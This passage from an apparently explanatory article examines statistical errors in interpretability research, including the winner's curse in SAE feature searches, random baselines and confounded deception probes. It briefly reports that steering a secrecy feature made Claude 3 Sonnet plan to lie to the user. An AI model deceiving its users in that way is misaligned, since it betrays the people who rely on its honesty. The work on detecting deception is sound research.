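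A strong correlation between just two features also makes it harder to distinguish any of the 512 features from its copy. The construction uses a single number s for all features, and s cannot exceed twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. If two features with unit variance have a correlation of 0.9, that eigenvalue is at most 0.1, so s is at most 0.2 and every copy has a correlation of at least 0.8 with its original.

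The claim about noise does not follow from the test. Knockoffs test whether a feature adds information about the label once all the other features are in the model. A feature that separates positive from negative reviews very well can fail because a near-copy is also in the model. The 383 unselected features may include many such features, as well as some with weak but real effects that the test missed.

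Knockoffs also leave effect sizes uncorrected. The winner's W of 1.553 is the largest of 512 values, so it is subject to the winner's curse just as the largest Cohen's d would be. The study reports a d of 1.79 between selected and rejected features as evidence of a meaningful separation, but this d compares the W values of groups that were chosen by W. Splitting pure normal noise into the top quarter and the rest would give a d of about 2.5.

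### More data, more entangled features

A valid test can still return too many features. *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello, 2025) uses SAE features to discover what a treatment changed in a randomised experiment. An SAE feature that mainly tracks one property often responds slightly to another, so a treatment that changes the second property also shifts the feature slightly. Mencattini et al. prove that as the sample or the effect grows, the probability that a Bonferroni test flags every such entangled feature approaches 1.

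Suppose a feature in the worked example has a true d of only 0.08 because it picks up a tenth of the deception signal. It has almost no chance of passing the Bonferroni threshold with 200 prompts per class, but it passes half the time with about 10,000. Such a pass is a true positive, since the feature does respond to deception, but counting it as a separate discovery would be misleading.

The proposed remedy, Neural Effect Search, selects features one at a time. It tests all features with a Bonferroni correction and keeps the significant one with the largest effect. It then retests the rest while holding the selected feature fixed, by comparing treated and untreated cases that have similar values of that feature. Features that showed an effect only because they were related to the selected one should no longer show it. The search continues until no remaining feature is significant.

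Mencattini and colleagues tested Neural Effect Search on simulated experiments built from photographs of faces, with two true effects. As the sample grew, all methods found both effects, but all except Neural Effect Search also returned many entangled features. Even when the researchers set the other methods to return exactly two features, these usually found the stronger effect and then another feature entangled with it. In a real experiment with 44 videos of ants, the search returned two of 4,608 features. One tracked grooming, which earlier studies had found to respond to the treatment. The other tracked a coloured mark in the background that happened to coincide with the treatment. The researchers dropped the Bonferroni correction because the sample was so small, so this result has no protection against false positives.

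The method's guarantee assumes that treatment is assigned at random and that the SAE keeps the true effects nearly separate. A probing study cannot randomly assign deception to existing texts, so holding one feature fixed can create new differences between the classes. The search also picks the feature with the largest estimated effect at every step, so the estimate for each selected feature still needs a correction for the winner's curse.

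### Reporting a group instead of one winner

Joint probes divide the credit for a signal among the features that share it. Suppose k features all have the same d and the same within-class correlation r. If the activations are normal with equal covariances in both classes, the best linear probe on standardised features gives each one the weight

d / [1 + (k − 1)r]

A deception feature with d = 0.80 gets a weight of 0.80 when it is the only feature in the probe. If the probe also includes near-copies from nine other layers, with a pairwise correlation of r = 0.9, each of the ten gets a weight of 0.09. Together, the ten separate the classes with d = 0.84, barely more than one alone.

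Small differences in d between correlated features can greatly change their probe weights. For two features with r = 0.9 and d values of 0.80 and 0.78, the weights are 0.52 and 0.32, and a new sample could easily reverse them. If the second feature had a d of 0.70, its weight would be −0.11, even though it is clearly more active on deceptive prompts. A sparsity penalty often goes further, keeping one feature and dropping the other. A low weight or absence from a sparse probe is therefore not evidence that a feature is unrelated to the concept.

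When the data cannot separate features that are near-copies of each other, a claim about the group is more reliable. In the search by Moghadasi and Ghaderi, the winner changed with the set of prompts but always came from the original top five, so a report on those five as a group would have been far more stable than a report on any one of them.

Two studies outside feature search illustrate this dependence. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, looked for question properties that predict a language model's errors. Six properties survived both the search and a held-out check, but five of them involved questions needing a long chain of lookups, and the researchers treat those five as one pattern. Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026), in *SeqMaestro*, searched DNA sequences for properties that predict where a gene-silencing mark returns first. Different models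 chose different versions of one property, the density of a two-letter sequence called CpG. The researchers' system merged these versions into a single feature, which reached a held-out AUC of 0.84 on its own, compared with at most 0.87 for models with ten features.

A probing team could group features by clustering their activations on unlabelled text, without using their effect sizes. It would then average the standardised activations within each group, compute one d per group and treat each group as a candidate. Fewer candidates would narrow the Bonferroni intervals only modestly, but the choice of winner would no longer depend on a lead of 0.02 over a nearly identical feature.

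Groups should contain only features whose activations rise and fall together. Clustering by correlation would put the fragments of a split feature in different groups, so the team would have to combine them by meaning, using descriptions written without the deception labels. A group's d doesn't show which member the model uses. To steer the model with a single feature from the group, the team should choose that feature by running an experiment on other prompts.

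## Errors that no winner's-curse correction removes

The corrections all estimate the d that the team would measure with unlimited prompts from the same source, but that d can be misleading. Suppose the word "secret" appears in 40 per cent of the team's deceptive prompts and 10 per cent of its honest ones, only because of how someone wrote them. An on/off feature that responds only to that word then has a true d of 0.74. The team would find the effect again in fresh prompts from the same source, although the feature has nothing to do with deception.

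The winner's estimate therefore has three parts:

X_w = θ_w + B_w + ε_w

Here θ_w is the separation due to the concept, B_w is the separation due to anything else that differs between the two sets of prompts, and ε_w is sampling error. The search favours features with large B_w and ε_w, but drawing new prompts resamples only ε_w.

Suppose that θ and B vary independently and normally around zero among the candidate features, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 (a value invented for illustration), and that σ is 0.1 as before. On average, four ninths of an estimate of 0.80 then comes from the concept, four ninths from other differences and one ninth from chance. Measuring the feature again would lower d to about 0.71, and half of that would still be spurious. With 5,500 prompts per class, chance would account for less than half a per cent of the estimate.

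### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, without a correction for multiple comparisons, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper argues that research on AI models has similar problems, and it distinguishes four kinds of failure. The examples in the last column apply them to the search for a deception feature:

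| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, random seed or settings, or lacks a correction for multiple comparisons | A search of pure noise returns d = 0.51 |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | The model spreads deception over many directions, but the team looks for a single feature |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Different sets of features each account for the same behaviour |
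| Mismatch between quantity and claim | The measured number is not what the claim is about | The team reports a difference between two sets of prompts as proof that the model represents deception |

Winner's-curse corrections address only the first kind, and only the part of it that comes from sampling prompts and choosing among candidates.

The paper's demonstration uses BERT, an early language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. In every layer, they tested whether the main directions of variation correlated with the label "positive" or "negative". Some correlations were significant at the 5 per cent level. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they expect that doing so would remove these results.

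They also trained a simple probe on each layer, and its cross-validated accuracy was better than chance. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so the average activation over a sentence still depends on which words it contains. A probe can learn from this that some words are more common in negative reviews. Its held-out score correctly measures how well the activations predict the label, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

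### Comparing a model with randomised copies of itself

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes testing for this by applying the same method to many copies of the network with random weights. The p-value is calculated as in a permutation test, with the random copies' scores in place of the scores from shuffled labels.

Randomising all the weights tests whether training mattered at all, while randomising only the layers above the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the input) tests whether the trained layers add anything.

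Three experiments, each with 100 random copies of BERT, show how much the baseline matters. When probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies. When probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies, with much smaller effect sizes than in the comparison with guessing. The other layers still contain part-of-speech information, but much of it was already in the word embeddings.

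The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small model Pythia-160M. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance, and random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the last layer. The trained network's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added some spatial structure. If the baseline had been guessing, the estimate of what those layers added would also have included the 38 per cent that random layers preserve.

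When a researcher picks the best layer, the test needs to correct for that choice. With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099, so no result can meet a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0042 for BERT's 12 layers. Max-statistic permutation avoids this problem by recording the highest score over all layers in each random copy.

A search for SAE features would also need an SAE for each random network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on random Pythia networks of many sizes in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, the features scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as features from trained models.

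A baseline that takes less compute keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested three versions in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. One fixed the feature directions at random values, another did the same to the weights that determine when features are active, and the third let the directions move only slightly from their random starting points. These baselines scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. A team that finds a deception feature with d = 0.80 could repeat its search on such an SAE. If the best feature there reached d = 0.75, the original result would be weak evidence that the trained SAE had isolated deception, even if 0.80 were the feature's true effect size.

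### Reasoning features that respond to a few words

Ma and colleagues tested whether features with large effect sizes detect what they seem to detect. They compared mathematical or general reasoning texts with ordinary web text. In the 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset that they describe in most detail, the top 100 features had a mean d between 0.675 and 1.043. With 1,000 texts per class, the largest d from noise alone among 16,384 features would be about 0.18, so sampling error cannot explain these results.

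The researchers then tried to show that the features were not about reasoning:

1. For each feature, they found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most strongly in reasoning texts.
2. They inserted a few of these into web texts, in several ways. For example, they added three single tokens, two two-token phrases or one three-token phrase.
3. They computed d between the altered and the original web texts, and classified the feature by its strongest response to any kind of insertion.
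4. For up to 20 of the features in each combination that had not responded, they had the language model Gemini 3 Pro guess what the feature detected and write counterexamples. These were texts without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning texts that did not.

Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features in each combination responded to the inserted tokens with a d of at least 0.2. Over all 14 combinations, 44 per cent responded with a d of at least 0.8, and 26 per cent did not respond. In the last step, Gemini found counterexamples for all 248 features that the researchers examined, and none of these features met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Many were active on phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

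The token result is strong evidence that wording explains much of the original effect, though taking the strongest response to several insertions makes the share of weak responders somewhat too high. The counterexamples are weaker evidence because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find a few texts that fooled each feature, and even a feature that tracked reasoning in most natural text might fail such a test. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features, since a model could spread reasoning over many of them.

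They also offer a theoretical reason why SAEs might favour wording. Suppose reasoning texts share one fixed cue, such as the word "wait", while everything else about the reasoning varies over n other directions. An SAE's sparsity penalty removes small activations, and variation spread over many directions consists of many small activations. If λ is the strength of the penalty and b the size of the variation, the share of the variation's squared size that survives is at most

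2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

With λ/b = 0.5, this limit is 74 per cent for 10 directions and 1.4 per cent for 100. The cue lies in a single direction and survives much more easily. The argument assumes an idealised SAE whose directions match the data, so it shows that the problem could arise but not how often it does.

Deception probes have similar problems. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two existing probes on texts that contained falsehoods but no intent to deceive, such as sarcasm, an actor's rehearsal of a deceptive line, or a translation of one. The probes often classified these as deceptive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examined probes that had learned to tell honest from deceptive instructions. The probes still separated the two when the model's responses were replaced with inserted ones that stated nothing true or false, so the model was not lying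 under either instruction.

Some associations reflect more than wording, however. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes predicted which capabilities a request called for. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B got every label right on 60 per cent of 220 requests with misleading wording, compared with 39 per cent for a classifier given only the set of words in each request. The probes had scored 94 per cent on ordinary requests, so they probably relied partly on wording.

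### A winner's curse that survives sample splitting

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that selection can inflate a result even when separate data are used to evaluate it. The paper studies decision-makers who fit a model to past data, choose the policy with the best predicted outcome, and use a second model to predict how well that policy would work. Fitting the second model to separate data makes the random errors of the two models independent. But if both models are wrong in the same way, the second prediction still contains the error that led to the choice.

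In their simplest example, a treatment's benefit rises in a straight line with the dose, peaks at dose t₀ and falls to zero at the full dose of 1. The analyst fits a straight line through zero. If t₀ is 0.9, the line fits most doses well, with a mean squared error of about 3 per cent of the squared peak benefit. But it predicts that the full dose will achieve 95 per cent of the peak benefit, so the analyst chooses the full dose, which does nothing. A second sample, however large, gives the same line and false prediction.

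Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could do better than random assignment. The usual method still estimated a gain in employment of about 60 per cent.

This result mostly does not apply to Cohen's d on fresh prompts. Bastani and colleagues note that the problem does not arise when there are finitely many options and each is measured by a simple average. A feature's d comes from such averages over texts the model has processed, so nobody has to predict an unobserved outcome.

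The result does apply when a model's output replaces a measurement. Suppose a language model labels the team's texts and tends to mislabel evasive answers as deceptive. The search will favour features that detect evasiveness, and those features will also score well on the confirmation set if the same model labels it. In the three-part formula, this labelling error is part of B. A second set of labels from people, or from a judge with different weaknesses, could expose the error.

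### Association, causal effect and usefulness

A feature that really tracks deception may still have little influence on the model's output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features in two Gemma 2 models separately on how closely they matched words in the input and how strongly they promoted related words in the output. Few features scored highly on both. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" but had an output score near zero, and strengthening it only made the model repeat words such as "school".

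Ranking features by d selects those most strongly associated with the input, so it can easily miss the best ones for steering. When Arad and colleagues removed features with low output scores, the steering score of SAEs on Gemma-2-9B rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20, but only from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31.

The texts that activate a feature may also be a poor guide to its causal effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined features whose most activating texts suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Steering with them made one model write in a contemplative voice and another speak as a collective "we". They also found three features that seemed dispensable when suppressed one at a time, but suppressing all three together made the model fail at unrelated tasks.

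*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of this problem. Two units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Removing one unit doesn't change the output because the other still turns it on. A alone, B alone, or both together explain the behaviour equally well, and only a different intervention can distinguish these explanations. Forcing A on when the input is off turns the output on, which shows that A matters, and the same is true for B.

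When Templeton and colleagues fixed a feature for secrecy at five times its highest observed activation, Claude 3 Sonnet planned to lie to the user. Fixing a feature for unsafe code at the same multiple of its maximum made the model write a security bug. These experiments show that safety-relevant features can influence behaviour, but they give little evidence of what the features do in ordinary use, where activations are far lower. Templeton and colleagues state that their work does not show that any features are useful for safety, only that many seem plausibly useful.

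A feature can be a useful warning sign without having a causal effect, so, as Gupta and colleagues point out, failed steering does not refute its usefulness for detection. But detection needs a much stronger association than d = 0.80. With normally distributed activations, a threshold that flags 1 per cent of honest texts would catch only about 6 per cent of deceptive ones. If one text in 1,000 were deceptive, only about one flagged text in 160 would be deceptive.

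### Why the effect size still needs correcting

Sampling error is the lesser problem only when there are enough prompts. Gupta and colleagues note that studies of deception and similar behaviours often rely on datasets in the low hundreds. With 50 prompts per class, noise alone would produce a largest d of about 1.03 in the worked example's search. With so few prompts, a team could spend weeks looking for a confound to explain an effect that is only noise.

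Tests for confounds and causal effects are also impractical to run on millions of features, so researchers need a ranking to decide which to test. If the candidates' estimates come from different numbers of prompts, an uncorrected ranking favours the noisiest ones. The effect size determines how large the next test must be. A follow-up with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a d of 0.80 needs about 25 prompts per class. If the true d is 0.55, as it would be with a hundred equal contenders, the same test has only a 49 per cent chance of detecting it.

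Interventions do not escape the winner's curse either. The experiments that Berman and colleagues study are randomised, so their estimates are causal, and the best treatment's effect is still overstated. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the best of K changes to an AI system. If there is no error common to all the changes, the expected overstatement is

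(1 − h²) · s · c_K

where s is the standard deviation of the measured effects, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and c_K is the expected largest of K standard normal draws. Suppose a team steers with 20 features, the measured effects on the rate of deceptive answers have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and half of the variance is noise. The best feature's effect is then overstated by about 9 points on average.

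Selected causal findings can be unstable, as research on circuits, the small subnetworks that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour, shows. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) computed the exact causal effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half of the mean. With a common gradient-based approximation, which circuit searches use for speed, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

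Variation of half the mean would do little harm by itself, since averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the standard error to 5 per cent of the mean. But a circuit includes only the connections that pass a cut-off, so small errors can change which ones it contains. Méloux and colleagues resampled their prompts 100 times and repeated the search each time. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56 per cent of all the connections that appeared in either. With new datasets of the same kind, the overlap was 79 per cent, so resampling may exaggerate the instability. Changing the search settings could matter even more. In one task, a circuit found with different settings and the most typical circuit shared only 9 per cent of all the connections that appeared in either. Intervals for sampling error do not account for that difference.

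*ObserverBench* (2026) used associations to choose candidates without relying on them as evidence. The study first ranked 784 attention heads by how strongly they attended to the relevant part of the prompt. It then disabled each of the top 32 in turn on a second set of prompts and chose eight by the lower ends of their bootstrap intervals, which penalises uncertain estimates. It tested those eight on 256 new prompts against heads that had similar properties but attended less to the relevant part. Disabling the chosen heads had a much larger effect than disabling the others, and the earlier selection did not inflate the estimate for the chosen heads because the prompts were new.
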